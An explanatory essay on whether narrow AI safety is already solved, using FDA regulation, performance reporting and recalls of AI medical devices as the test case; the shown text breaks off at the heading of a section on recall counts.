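# Is the safety of narrow AI already solved? The evidence from regulated medical devices

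## What does the claim say, and why test it on medical AI?

Narrow artificial intelligence (AI) is software that performs one task or a small set of tasks. Examples include programs that look for bleeding on brain scans, face-matching systems, chess engines and AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. Most narrow systems learn from past cases with known answers. A training procedure adjusts the program until its outputs match those answers well enough to be useful on new cases. With general-purpose AI, such as the large language models behind ChatGPT and Claude, the same model can draft a letter, write code or comment on a scan.

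Narrow AI already does consequential work in medicine. Companies sell software that reads X-rays, measures the heart on ultrasound and warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates many of these products as medical devices and keeps public records of what goes wrong with them after sale.

Those records are relevant to a wider argument about which kind of AI to build. Some researchers who fear that general AI will escape human control want developers to make task-specific systems instead. Their proposal relies on the idea that limiting a system to a stated purpose makes its risks known and manageable, which might be called bounded-purpose safety. How plausible this idea is depends a good deal on how strongly it is stated.

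### Three versions of the claim

In its weakest form, the claim is that narrow AI cannot seize control from people. A program that only outputs a probability of bleeding cannot acquire money or copy itself, and its training never rewarded plans that extend beyond the scan it is analyzing. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville who argues that nobody will be able to control a superintelligence, distinguished tools from agents in a *Q&A* with UofL News (2024). With a tool such as a hammer, the person holding it decides whether to build a house or kill someone. The physicist Anthony Aguirre, in *Keep the Future Human* (2025), attributes the danger to the combination of autonomy, generality and intelligence, by which he means competence at tasks. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, is highly competent but narrow, and Aguirre puts it among the least problematic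 systems. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses the same three-part scheme and lists limiting an agent's autonomy as one way to avoid hazardous capabilities.

Few people would dispute this version of the claim for medical devices. The devices' records cannot test it, because nobody expected devices such as mammogram readers to take control from people.

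A stronger version, which most of the named advocates hold, is that the risks of narrow AI are manageable with effort. Aguirre and the physicist Max Tegmark use "Tool AI" to mean AI that stays under human control, which includes narrow systems and some general ones. Aguirre's chapter *Engineering the future* describes Tool AI as "(probably, in principle) manageable" and answers "maybe" to the question of whether people can in fact manage it. Aguirre does not call tools inherently safe, and favors a chainsaw over a pet tiger only because the chainsaw is not inherently unsafe.

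In *The Hopium Wars* (2024), Tegmark argues that legally binding safety standards can manage the risks of tool AI, as they do for drugs, aircraft and restaurant food. The Future of Life Institute, in *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (2025), turned this into a scale based on how many of Aguirre's three properties a system has to a high degree. A system with none faces no requirements. With one, national authorities audit it, which includes having testers try to make it misbehave. With two, the company must quantify the risk of major harm and show that it is below an authorised level. A system with all three needs a mathematical proof that people can control it.

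A program that reads medical scans is not general, and the Future of Life Institute lists image classifiers among its examples of systems without strong autonomy. If the program reads scans as well as a human expert, it is strong in one property, and the scale requires an audit but no number. If it reads them worse than an expert, it is strong in none, and the scale sets no requirements for it. This ranking makes sense for the danger the scale's designers had in mind, that AI escapes control. It is the wrong order for patients, because the less competent program is more dangerous to them. Device law would still apply to both programs, so the gap is partly theoretical.

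The definition has a similar gap. Tegmark defines a tool as an AI system that people can control and that helps them with a particular aim. This makes "tool AI is controllable" true by definition and leaves open which products qualify. A controllable system can also be inaccurate. A hospital can switch off a sepsis alarm at any time, but patients can still die if the alarm misses their sepsis.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, extend the view that narrow AI is manageable to AI in general. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they describe AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control, without drastic policy or technical breakthroughs. They count the FDA's supervision of medical devices among the things that already slow the spread of AI where mistakes could do serious harm.

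In its strongest form, the claim that narrow AI safety is solved means that developers and regulators already know how to build, test and supply such systems so that harm stays within known and acceptable bounds. No prominent author appears to say this outright. Sam Relins and Daniel Birks come closest in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026). Writing about police use of AI, they say that the error rates of narrow tools can be calculated, that findings from one deployment carry over to others, and that decades of research and operational experience have produced tested practices for deploying such tools safely. But they add that none of this guarantees that any system is safe, and they cite the record of narrow AI in criminal justice as proof.

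In *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Yampolskiy argues that a static program that plays tic-tac-toe is "in every sense fully controllable, explainable and safe" because people can verify it in its source code. He leaves other easy and average cases to future work. A medical device is very different from a tic-tac-toe program. There are 19,683 ways to fill nine squares with a cross, a nought or a blank, and a computer can check them all in a moment. A grey image of 500 by 500 pixels with 256 shades has 256 to the power of 250,000 possible versions, and the program that reads it consists mostly of learned numbers that no one can check line by line.

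So the strong version is mainly an unstated premise. In September 2026 the podcast The Great Simplification asked Yampolskiy what would happen if everybody came to share the fear of superintelligence. He answered that humanity would forgo it and get all the economic and knowledge benefits from narrow systems, including cures for specific diseases. The Future of Life Institute expects Tool AI to save millions of lives a year on the roads and greatly improve cancer diagnosis. These benefits require tools that keep working, year after year, for the people who depend on them. Neither source claims that this has been achieved, but a reader who takes the benefits for granted when weighing them against the risks of general AI has implicitly accepted that the safety of narrow AI is close to solved.

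### What narrowness should provide

A narrow system has a limited set of outputs. A bleeding detector takes in a scan and puts out a score, and if something goes wrong inside it, the result is still a score. Apart from breakdowns and delays, it can make only two mistakes, flagging a healthy patient or missing an ill one. This limit, together with the absence of long-range plans, addresses the fear that AI will work against its owners. It does little to prevent the detector from being wrong, so advocates rely on testing for that.

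Jennifer Wang, Andrew Selbst and colleagues, in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025), describe how task-specific AI is tested. Before training a model, developers set aside some of their cases as a holdout set. They then run the finished model on these cases and compare its outputs with the known answers. Such a test has three advantages when the model is narrow. The target is obvious because the model has one job. Evaluators can define the range of inputs and check that the test covers it. Other evaluators can repeat the test with the same inputs and measures and get the same result. Wang and colleagues present these as reasonable expectations and concede that technical and institutional difficulties remain.

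Relins and Birks add that once errors can be counted, evaluators can compare error rates across ethnicity, gender and age groups. Evaluators can also vary the inputs one at a time to learn which ones drive a prediction, and so catch a model that relies on a coincidence in its training data. Developers can document the uses they have validated. Relins and Birks also think the expense of building narrow tools helps, because it keeps their number small enough for regulators and auditors to keep up.

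Yampolskiy's example on The Great Simplification was a program that schedules flights. A tester can check for "specific predictable edge cases", such as a flight that departs after the date the traveller must arrive. Nobody can do this for an AI that does novel physics, because nobody knows in advance what it will come up with.

The flight scheduler is an easy case, though, because a tester can write down in advance the rules that a wrong itinerary would break. No comparable rule exists for bleeding on a scan. If one did, a programmer could have written it into ordinary software, and Relins and Birks note that developers turn to machine learning for exactly those tasks that resist such rules. The tester of a scan reader therefore has to rely on a sample of past patients with known diagnoses. If an unusual kind of patient is missing from that sample, nobody will have listed that edge case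 for testing.

Another weakness of the sample is that it normally comes from the same hospitals, years and record systems as the training data. Wang and colleagues observe that evaluation reuses the same data pipelines, so a flaw in the pipeline will go undetected. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute describes a sepsis predictor from Epic, which sells hospital record systems. The predictor seemed highly accurate in internal validation, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and swamped physicians with false alerts. The error rate calculated in validation was therefore of no use to the hospitals. One of the predictor's inputs was whether a physician had already prescribed antibiotics, which physicians do to treat sepsis. The test data contained that clue because the patients' stays were over, but it was missing for patients whose sepsis nobody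 had yet spotted.

The claim also depends on what counts as narrow. A company can build a product on a general-purpose language model and offer it for a single task. Relins and Birks argue that such a product is still general-purpose AI because it keeps the properties of the underlying model. Wang and colleagues say the same of general models that developers have adjusted for one prediction task. If they are right, a good safety record for purpose-built scan readers would not show that a chatbot relabelled as a scan reader is safe.

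### How a narrow system can still do harm

One objection to the programme is that narrow capabilities can be dangerous too. An article in Transformer, *AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous*, accepts that losing control of AI depends on general intelligence, but argues that many other disasters do not. A model with powerful biological capabilities could help a malicious expert develop a new weapon, and large cyberattacks don't require general intelligence either. This seems right, but medical devices offer almost no evidence on it, because a scan reader in the wrong hands can still only read scans.

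Medical devices provide much more evidence about a more ordinary kind of harm, where the system fails at its own job. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker, in *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (2016), collected AI failures from 1959 onwards and drew a general rule from them: "An AI designed to do X will eventually fail to do X." From this rule they predicted, among other things, that AI doctors would misdiagnose some patients in ways a real doctor would not. They admit that the rule may look trivial, and taken alone it nearly is, since every thermometer and surgeon also fails eventually. The important questions are how often a system fails, for whom, and whether anyone finds out. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker rated the failures of narrow AI as moderate, about as serious as breaches of computer security.

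The Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*, from 2024, explains that mild rating more clearly. In it, Yampolskiy said that nobody had yet made any system safe at the level of capability it displays. The claim covers all systems, but the supporting example was language models, which are general systems. People had tricked every one of them into doing things its developers did not intend. But Yampolskiy also said that a system's capabilities limit the damage it can do, and that people get a second chance with narrow AI, as they do with a stolen password, but would not get one with a superintelligence.

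This fits with the later remark about flight schedulers. Yampolskiy's case for narrow AI has always allowed for failure. He argues that testers can look for many of the failures beforehand, and that people survive the rest and can make repairs. The second point needs some qualification in a hospital, where a patient may not survive a bleed that the software missed. Repairs may still help later patients if somebody notices the error.

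The advocates say little about plain error, though it is the most ordinary failure of a narrow tool. Aguirre's chapter discusses other risks of Tool AI at some length: access to knowledge about weapons, impersonation and fraud, lost jobs, and manipulation of users. It gives only part of a sentence each to the case in which an AI "simply does a worse job" and to the weaknesses that come with narrowness. That is understandable in an essay about superintelligence.

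### Four tests of "solved"

"Solved" cannot reasonably mean free of error. Relins and Birks point out that any such model will sometimes be wrong, and that safety depends on whether the error rate is known, in which direction the errors fall, and whether the rate is acceptable given the consequences. Other industries judge safety the same way. Tegmark cites jet engines, whose failure rate must be below one in a million per hour, and nuclear reactors, with a risk of meltdown below one in a million per year. Medical software need not match those figures, since the doctors it assists make far more mistakes than that. The relevant lesson is that someone worked out and defended each figure before the machine went into service.

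Four conditions together would justify the word:

1. The failure rate is known before use.
2. That rate holds across places, people and time.
3. Somebody notices the failures that do occur.
4. Somebody corrects them before they do much harm.

Aguirre wants the failure rate to be known in advance, and writes that a guarantee should be a number together with a reason to believe it. This demand is aimed at systems with some autonomy, but its logic doesn't depend on autonomy, and a hospital that buys a scan reader has the same need. Epic's predictor came with a number, but the reason to believe the number matters just as much.

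Advocates want to reuse evidence, so they need the rate to hold elsewhere. Relins and Birks argue that a finding about a narrow system in one setting is evidence about the same task in another, because the task is stable. In medicine the task may well be stable while nearly everything around it changes, including the scanners, the mix of patients and the habits of the staff who enter the data. The direct way to check whether the rate holds is external validation, which means testing the finished model on patients from a place that supplied none of its training data.

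The conditions about noticing and correcting failures come from the argument from second chances. A plane crash is obvious, but a patient whose tumour the software missed looks healthy until symptoms appear, and even then the family and the physician may never connect the late diagnosis with the software. A maker can repair software in every hospital at once, which no one can do with a faulty hip implant. But the fault was also in every hospital at once, so the harm depends on how many patients the software assessed between the first failure and the repair.

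These four conditions can partly compensate for one another. If failures are quick to detect and easy to fix, it matters less that the developers estimated the failure rate badly. The safety of narrow AI could therefore still be called "manageable", but not "solved", if the evidence on one condition were poor.

### Medicine as a test case

Medical AI is a fair place to apply these tests because it has the features on which the advocates rely. Each product has a stated purpose. A regulator stands between the maker and the market. After sale, makers and hospitals send reports to public databases, which is more than one can say for software that screens job applicants or tenants. The advocates also chose the comparison themselves. Tegmark wants AI companies to face something like FDA approval, and the Future of Life Institute cites the way the agency weighs the side effects of drugs. (Both have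 drugs in mind, and most AI devices reach the US market by a lighter route.)

This makes medicine something of a best case, at least institutionally. If safety is unsolved here, with purpose, regulator and records all in place, it would be surprising to find it solved in fields that lack them. A clean record in medicine would be weaker evidence that narrow AI is safe elsewhere, because it might be due more to the regulator than to narrowness. It would then give little reason to expect unregulated tools to be safe.

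In other respects medicine is a poor guide, because its errors usually harm one patient at a time. Even a bad device will not produce the kind of disaster that Transformer's article describes, so medical AI's safety record, good or bad, can't show that a narrow tool for designing viruses is safe. But Relins and Birks point out that automation can carry a single flaw to many people at once. For example, software that tends to miss a certain kind of abnormality on scans will have the same flaw in every hospital that uses it.

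Medicine is also harder than many bounded tasks. Bodies vary, diseases change, and specialists may disagree about what a scan shows, which leaves testers without a firm right answer. Problems with sepsis alarms therefore do not imply problems with simpler systems, such as software that sorts parcels.

It is also hard to tell how much of a device's safety record is due to its model. A maker may recall a device over a labelling error while the model works as designed. A nurse may ignore a correct alarm. A clinician may catch the software's mistakes, so that a poor model has a good record. We learn little about the model from such cases, but they are still relevant to the claim, because its manageable version always included institutions, with their standards, audits, regulators and people in charge. If the rules fail while the model works, that is evidence against the practical part of the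 claim but not the technical part.

### Measuring a medical model

The evidence is reported in a few measures, and most disputes about medical AI depend on which one someone quoted. A single invented example is enough to define them.

Suppose a model examines the head scans of 1,000 patients, of whom 70 have a bleed. Its sensitivity, the share of ill patients it flags, is 80%. Its specificity, the share of healthy patients it leaves unflagged, is 90%. It therefore catches 56 of the 70 bleeds and misses 14. It also wrongly flags 93 of the 930 patients without a bleed. A doctor looking at a flagged patient will want to know the chance that the flag is right. This is the positive predictive value, which here is 56 out of 149, or 38%.

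Now the hospital uses the same model on a group in which only 10 patients in 1,000 have a bleed. The model's sensitivity and specificity are the same as before.

| | 70 ill in 1,000 | 10 ill in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients caught | 56 | 8 |
| Ill patients missed | 14 | 2 |
| Healthy patients flagged | 93 | 99 |
| All flagged patients | 149 | 107 |
| Positive predictive value | 38% | 7% |

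More than nine flags in ten are now false. In general, with the prevalence being the share of patients who are ill,

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)).

As prevalence falls, there are fewer true flags, while the number of false ones stays about the same. A maker can therefore truthfully advertise the 80% and 90% figures for a product that a ward may find close to useless.

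Small samples add further uncertainty. The sensitivity of 80% is based on 70 ill patients, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 69% to 88% (a 95% confidence interval). In the second group, where 8 of 10 bleeds were detected, the interval runs from about 49% to 94%. If a disease is rare, even a study of thousands of patients can include too few ill ones to give a precise estimate of how many a model misses.

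Most models produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a patient is flagged. A lower threshold catches more ill patients but also flags more healthy ones. To compare models without fixing a threshold, researchers use the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen ill patient a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin, and 1 is a perfect ranking. In the example, there are 70 × 930 = 65,100 possible pairs of an ill patient and a healthy one. An AUC of 0.85 means that the ill patient has the higher score in about 55,300 of them, with ties counting as half.

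The AUC is widely used and easy to read too much into. It does not depend on how common the disease is, so the model in the table could have the same AUC in both groups while its positive predictive value fell from 38% to 7%. It also does not measure whether the reported risks match the actual risks. Halving every risk that a model reports would leave the AUC unchanged, because the patients would still be ranked in the same order.

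Measuring calibration would reveal the change. Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. If a well-calibrated model assigns a 20% risk to each of 100 patients, about 20 of them turn out to be ill. When doctors act on the predicted risk itself, for instance by treating everyone above 10%, poor calibration leads to wrong treatment even if the model ranks patients very well.

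### When the data change

Dataset shift is any difference between the data developers used to build a model and the data the model receives in use. Its three basic forms worsen different measures of the model's performance.

The inputs can change, as when a hospital buys a scanner that produces sharper images or begins to see older patients. The link between a given image and the disease may not have changed, but the model now works on images unlike those it was trained on, and no one knows what errors it will make on them.

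The disease can become more or less common, as in the table. If ill and healthy patients each look the same as before, sensitivity and specificity don't change, and the harm is to positive predictive value and calibration. A model trained on the first group that reports a 38% risk for every flagged patient would overstate the risk fivefold in the second group.

The link between inputs and disease can also change, so that the same findings mean something different. In early 2020, COVID-19 became a far more likely explanation for fever, cough and a certain haze on a chest scan, but no model from the year before could have diagnosed it. A change in treatment or in the official definition of a disease can have a similar effect. Any of the measures may then get worse, however careful the original testing was.

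The three changes often occur together. A model that moves from an emergency department to a screening clinic meets different patients, less disease and probably different scanners. Some of these changes are easier for a hospital to spot than others. A technician can detect new kinds of images by comparing this month's scans with last year's, without knowing any diagnoses. But the hospital can discover that the same image now means something else only by learning which patients were ill, which can take months or years for a slow disease.

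## What must a medical AI show before it is sold?

Suppose a company wants to sell American hospitals software that flags bleeding on head scans. The FDA treats software as a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease, so the company needs the agency's permission. The company has to state what the product is for and which conditions, patients and settings it covers. The stated purpose of a narrow AI therefore becomes a legal text, which the maker has a good deal of freedom in writing.

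The claims a company makes for its software affect what it has to prove. The FDA distinguishes software that marks suspicious areas on an image, software that scores how suspicious an area is, and triage software, which only moves urgent scans up the radiologist's reading list. One model could support all three claims. Triage is probably the easiest to defend, because a radiologist will read every scan anyway, and if the software misses a bleed, the scan waits its normal turn.

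### Three routes to the market

The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. *FDA Oversight* (Sandalow, Adams and Loud, 2025), a brief for the Bipartisan Policy Center, gives the tongue depressor as an example of class I. Class III is for life-sustaining devices and others that pose a significant risk. Most AI products are in class II, between the two. The route to market depends on the class and on whether a similar device is already on sale.

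| Route | Products it covers | What the maker must show | AI devices authorised by July 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | Devices similar to one already on the market | Substantial equivalence to that device, often without a clinical trial | 668 |
| De Novo classification | New kinds of device with low to moderate risk | Safety and effectiveness, under controls that the FDA sets for the new type | 20 |
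| Premarket approval | High-risk devices | Strong clinical evidence of safety and effectiveness | 3 |

Premarket approval is the closest of these routes to the drug approval that Tegmark presents as a model for AI. Of 691 AI devices, 3 went through premarket approval and 96.7% went through the 510(k) route.

De Novo classification matters more than its 20 devices suggest, because each decision makes it easier for similar products to follow. The maker of the first product of a type has to justify it, and the FDA then writes rules for that type. Makers of later products can use 510(k) and cite the first one. In June 2026, for example, the Federal Register (2026) carried an FDA order about a type of radiology AI that had entered the market through De Novo.

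### The detector's path through 510(k)

A device type for triage software already exists, so the bleeding detector can take the 510(k) route. The company looks for a predicate, which is a legally marketed device to compare it with. Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, the two are substantially equivalent if they have the same intended use and the same technological characteristics. The technology may differ if it raises no different questions of safety and effectiveness and the company's data show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate.

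For an AI that reads scans, those data are usually measures such as sensitivity and specificity from a test on past patients' scans, with specialists' readings treated as the right answers. FDA reviewers can ask questions, put the application on hold until the company supplies more data, or insist on more modest claims. If they are satisfied, they clear the device. Sandalow and colleagues stress that clearance means the device meets the legal standard relative to its predicate, not that the FDA has confirmed a benefit to patients.

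Harrison.ai obtained FDA 510(k) clearance for software that checks brain scans for strokes caused by blocked arteries. According to AuntMinnie's *Harrison.ai wins U.S. FDA clearance for acute infarct triage*, the company reports a sensitivity of 89.2% on thin image slices and 85.7% on thick ones. Out of 1,000 such strokes, the software would miss about 108 on thin slices and 143 on thick ones. A buyer needs to know that using thick slices would mean about a third more misses.

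Products are also getting broader. In November 2026 the FDA cleared a2z-Omni-Triage, which checks scans of the abdomen and pelvis for nine findings, including a perforated bowel and a fractured tailbone, as Hall reported in *FDA Clears Emerging AI Triage Software for Nine Findings on Abdominopelvic CT* (2026). A product like this has nine sensitivities and nine specificities, and its false alarms add up. If each of nine checks had a specificity of 95% and their errors were independent, the software would wrongly flag 37% of patients who had none of the nine conditions. (The 95% is an assumption for the sake of the arithmetic, not a figure for this product.)

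### How far back a predicate can go

A predicate may have had its own predicate, and the chain can go back several generations. Roughly a third of the AI devices cleared through 510(k) descend from devices without AI. For instance, a program that a radiologist uses to outline a tumour by hand could be the predicate for one that proposes an outline by fixed rules, which could in turn be the predicate for one that learned to draw outlines from examples. Some chains can reach back to products that were already on sale when Congress created the present system in 1976 and never had to go through it.

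When each new device is judged by its equivalence to the previous one, small losses in performance can add up. If the original device had a sensitivity of 90% and each successor were two percentage points worse, the fifth successor would have a sensitivity of 80%. Each drop would be too small to detect in a test on a few hundred patients, so every comparison would look acceptable. Equivalence to the previous device can't rule out this decline, but reviewers can prevent it by asking for a fixed minimum performance. The example is hypothetical and doesn't show that any series of devices has declined this way.

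In *Rebooting FDA Regulation of Medical AI*, Kim (2026), a fellow in law and computer science at Ohio State University, objects to the comparison itself. Kim argues that Congress designed device law for physical objects, while a learned model is a set of statistical relationships, and calls equivalence "fundamentally incompatible" with machine learning. The objection has some merit. Two hip implants of the same shape and metal will probably wear in similar ways, but two bleeding detectors with the same design may fail on different patients if they were trained on different scans. Similar technology is therefore weak evidence of similar errors. Only test results can show whether the errors are similar, and the main dispute is about how good the tests are.

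### Is the review too light or too heavy?

Kim thinks the 510(k) review is far too light and describes it as rubber-stamping untested AI. The best evidence against that description comes from a dispute in which the industry complained that the review was too burdensome.

In October 2025 a consultancy acting for Harrison.ai petitioned the FDA to exempt four types of radiology software, including triage software, from 510(k). A company that already had a clearance for such software could add new capabilities without a new application if it agreed to study them after sale, according to AuntMinnie's *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI*. Harrison.ai argues in *Closing the AI Innovation Gap* that the United States may be short of up to 42,000 radiologists by 2033. It says AI helps with only about 1% of diagnostic radiology tasks there, a fraction of the level in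 Europe and Asia, and blames regulation for the difference.

This argument deserves weight. Keeping a good detector off the market also harms patients whose scans nobody reads in time, though no database records those harms. Sandalow and colleagues report that some makers have abandoned promising tools because authorisation is costly and complex. Triage software also leaves the final reading to a radiologist, which is a reason to require less of it than of software that decides alone.

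The FDA refused the petition on 1 April 2026. In its reply, which Carey summarised in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, the agency reviewed several years of clearances under one product code for software that helps detect or diagnose disease. It had put every one of these applications on hold before clearing it, always partly because of defects in the performance testing or its results. Many of the companies already had an authorisation for similar software.

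This suggests that the agency's review is more than a formality. The evidence is the agency's own account and covers only one product code, and some of the defects may have been minor. Still, it bears on the wider claim that the safety of narrow AI is already solved. The tasks were bounded, the developers were often experienced, and the regulator had told them what it wanted. If testing a narrow system were routine, at least some of these applications should have passed without questions about their tests.

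The petition also argued that radiologists would easily notice if a product's performance changed. The FDA answered that doctors may not know the true diagnosis until after the software's error has led to a wrong one. On a screening mammogram, for example, a doctor often cannot tell a true alarm from a false one without a biopsy.

Radiologists' organisations did not side with the company either. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) objected that the exemption would let entirely new products into hospitals without review, including ones with novel designs and data sources. It added that most imaging models have been trained only on past data. The American College of Radiology was more open to the idea, but according to AuntMinnie's *ACR sends FDA a wish list for AI device 510(k) exemption petition*, it wanted fewer eligible products, more transparency, and compulsory participation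 in independent registries that monitor performance.

FDA's *CDRH New* (2026), a log of announcements from the agency's device center, lists another Federal Register notice on 16 September about exempting these types of software. Triage software was still going through 510(k) in November, when FDA cleared a2z-Omni-Triage.

Overall, the evidence supports keeping the review for AI that reads scans more than it supports the criticism that the review has no substance. It is harder to say whether the review requires the right level of proof, because outsiders see so little of that proof.

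### Software that needs no clearance

Some clinical software is sold without FDA review. Programs for billing and scheduling do not count as devices. For certain low-risk devices, the FDA exercises enforcement discretion, which means the law still covers them but the agency does not expect an application.

The more difficult cases involve clinical decision support, software that gives doctors recommendations. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress excluded some of it from the definition of a device, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) gives the agency's current interpretation. The software has to meet four criteria:

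- It does not acquire, process or analyze medical images, or signals from laboratory tests and similar sources.
- It displays, analyzes or prints medical information, such as a patient's record.
- It supports health professionals or gives them recommendations.
- It lets them review the basis of a recommendation for themselves, so that they need not rely mainly on the software.

The bleeding detector needs clearance because it analyzes an image, according to the summary of the law in Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026). Explaining its results on the screen would not change that. A program that reads the same patient's notes and suggests a drug might not need clearance, although a wrong drug can do as much harm as a missed bleed. Whether a program needs clearance depends more on the kind of input it uses and on whether the doctor can check its reasoning than on how much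 harm an error could do.

The FDA drew this boundary tightly in its 2022 guidance. Software for urgent decisions, or software that combined many kinds of data in ways a doctor could not follow, was likely to count as a device. Scott Gottlieb, who led the agency from 2017 to 2019, argued in *New FDA Policies Could Limit the Full Value of AI in Medicine* (2025) that this went too far. He warned that a single AI feature might turn an entire electronic record system into a device, and that makers would leave such features out. He proposed that tools that inform doctors without deciding for them should skip premarket review if they meet FDA criteria for design and validation. The agency would then check their value in use.

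New FDA guidance of 6 January 2026 moved some way in this direction. The agency had previously objected to software that gives a doctor a single recommendation instead of a list of options. It now exercises enforcement discretion if only one option is clinically appropriate. The software must still meet the other criteria, as Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes. The FDA does not define "clinically appropriate", according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), so in practice the maker has to judge this first.

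In the same week, the agency also relaxed its policy on wellness products that measure things like blood glucose, as National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026) reports. On 7 January it withdrew its guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software, which JD Supra's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* describes as part of a significant shift. Software that reads scans must still be reviewed, but these changes mean that hospitals can use a growing range of clinical software whose error rates no regulator has examined.

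Products built on generative AI are a separate problem because a model that can write anything can make many kinds of mistakes. In August, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on how to test these products and invited comments until 19 October. The options include benchmarks and clinical confirmation.

### The European route

In Europe, the maker of a bleeding detector applies to a notified body, an organisation that a national government has designated to assess devices, rather than to a single agency like the FDA. If the assessment succeeds, the maker puts the CE mark on the product. The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 requires a clinical evaluation, for which the maker may under some conditions use data on an equivalent device. The European system therefore also allows comparison, but does not base the whole decision on it.

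The EU's AI Act adds duties on matters such as data quality, record-keeping and human oversight. The Act as passed in 2024 applied these duties to AI in medical devices from August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until August 2028. European buyers get less to read than American ones in one respect, because the Medical Device Regulation requires a public summary of safety and clinical performance only for implants and the highest-risk class, which would not normally include a triage tool.

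### What the public can see

The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* is the official list of authorised products. According to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*, it had 1,614 entries after the update of 4 September 2026, up from 1,451 a year earlier. About three quarters are for radiology. The count is only a rough guide to the number of products. A product with several clearances can appear several times, and the FDA finds entries largely by searching its documents for AI-related terms, so it may miss a device described in other terms.

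Most entries have a public summary of the evidence. Researchers who reviewed the summaries of all 691 AI devices that the FDA authorised between September 1995 and July 2023 found that 323 (46.7%) gave no study design and 660 (95.5%) gave no information on patients' demographics. Only 53 devices had evidence from prospective studies, in which researchers collect the data after planning the test. Six summaries cited a randomised trial, and three reported what happened to patients, such as whether they survived.

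When the summaries gave a test's size, it was usually small. The median was 300 people, and the middle half of the studies had between 135 and 700. The smallest had 5 people and the largest had 374,160. Only 127 summaries gave the number of sites, and the median was four.

Reporting has improved on bias but worsened on safety. Of the devices authorised from 2021 onwards, 19.3% had some assessment of bias between groups of patients, up from 2.5% before. The share with a safety assessment fell from 36.8% to 13.4%.

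A device's public summary may omit evidence that the FDA reviewed. Carey notes in *Radiology drives July FDA AI-enabled medical device update* that the FDA publishes only "releasable information" and leaves out most of what companies submit. AuntMinnie's *FDA updates its list of AI, machine learning-enabled medical devices* quotes the agency as saying that its reviews of listed devices include "an evaluation of appropriate study diversity". That could be true even though 95.5% of the summaries have no demographic data, because the reviewers may have seen figures that hospitals cannot check.

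### Can a buyer learn the failure rate?

The first condition for calling narrow AI safety solved is that the failure rate is known before use. The public record for AI devices as a group does not meet this condition, because only 24.0% of the 691 summaries reported sensitivity and only 22.0% reported specificity.

The share of detectors with a published sensitivity is probably higher than a quarter, because these percentages also count many AI devices that do not diagnose anything. Of the 211 devices that the FDA added to its list in July 2025, 58 were under a code for image processing and management, and sensitivity may have no clear meaning for software that only sharpens a picture. The buyer of a stroke or bleeding detector can often find a published sensitivity.

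The buyer then has to ask how precise the sensitivity figure is. Suppose the test had the median size of 300 patients, and 21 of them, or 7%, had a bleed. If the software caught 17, its sensitivity in the test was 81%, but the true value could plausibly be between 60% and 92%. A maker can narrow the range by choosing a sample in which half the patients have a bleed. If the software caught 120 of those 150 bleeds, the range would be about 73% to 86%. But the buyer would then have to work out the positive predictive value from the local prevalence.

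Knowing that a detector is substantially equivalent to its predicate helps a buyer only if the buyer knows how well the predicate performed, and the predicate's summary may have just as little detail as the detector's. A hospital can ask the company for the full test report, or run the software on its own past scans before buying it. Testing on its own scans gives the most relevant results, but requires staff and diagnosed cases that a small hospital may not have.

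Better labels would help. In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA recommended that makers of AI devices publish performance measures, known risks and sources of bias, and AI is among the agency's guidance priorities for fiscal 2027, as Taylor reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (2026). But even a complete label can only give the failure rate for the patients in the maker's test, and the typical test covered about four sites.

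## How often are AI medical devices recalled?

Recalls are the most formal record of faults in AI devices after they go on sale. A recall is a company's removal or correction of a product that breaks the laws the FDA enforces, when the violation is serious enough for the agency to take legal action, such as seizing the product. Because corrections count, the recall of a faulty bleeding detector may consist of an update that hospitals install while they keep using the product.

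Companies nearly always start recalls themselves. When a company learns that its product breaks the rules, it begins removing or correcting the product and notifies the FDA, which reviews the company's plan, assesses the danger to health and assigns the recall to a class. The FDA can order a recall if a company refuses, but has rarely needed to. Companies must report a correction to the FDA if they make it to reduce a risk to health. A company that considers a bug harmless may therefore fix it without telling the agency, so the recall record depends partly on companies' judgement.

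The FDA's definitions, in *Recalls*, distinguish three classes. Class I means a reasonable probability of serious harm or death. Class II means that the harm may be temporary or reversible, or that the probability of serious harm is remote. In class III, the product is unlikely to harm anyone. (The numbers run the opposite way from the FDA's classes of device, in which class III is the riskiest.)

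A recall's class is a forecast of harm, and it can be a poor guide to how much damage a product did. *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices Undergoing US Food and Drug Administration* (Dubin, Simon and colleagues, 2021) compares a metal hip implant, which had a class II recall, with a surgical stapler, which had a class I recall. The hip implant did far more harm to public health.

### Three counts of recalled AI devices

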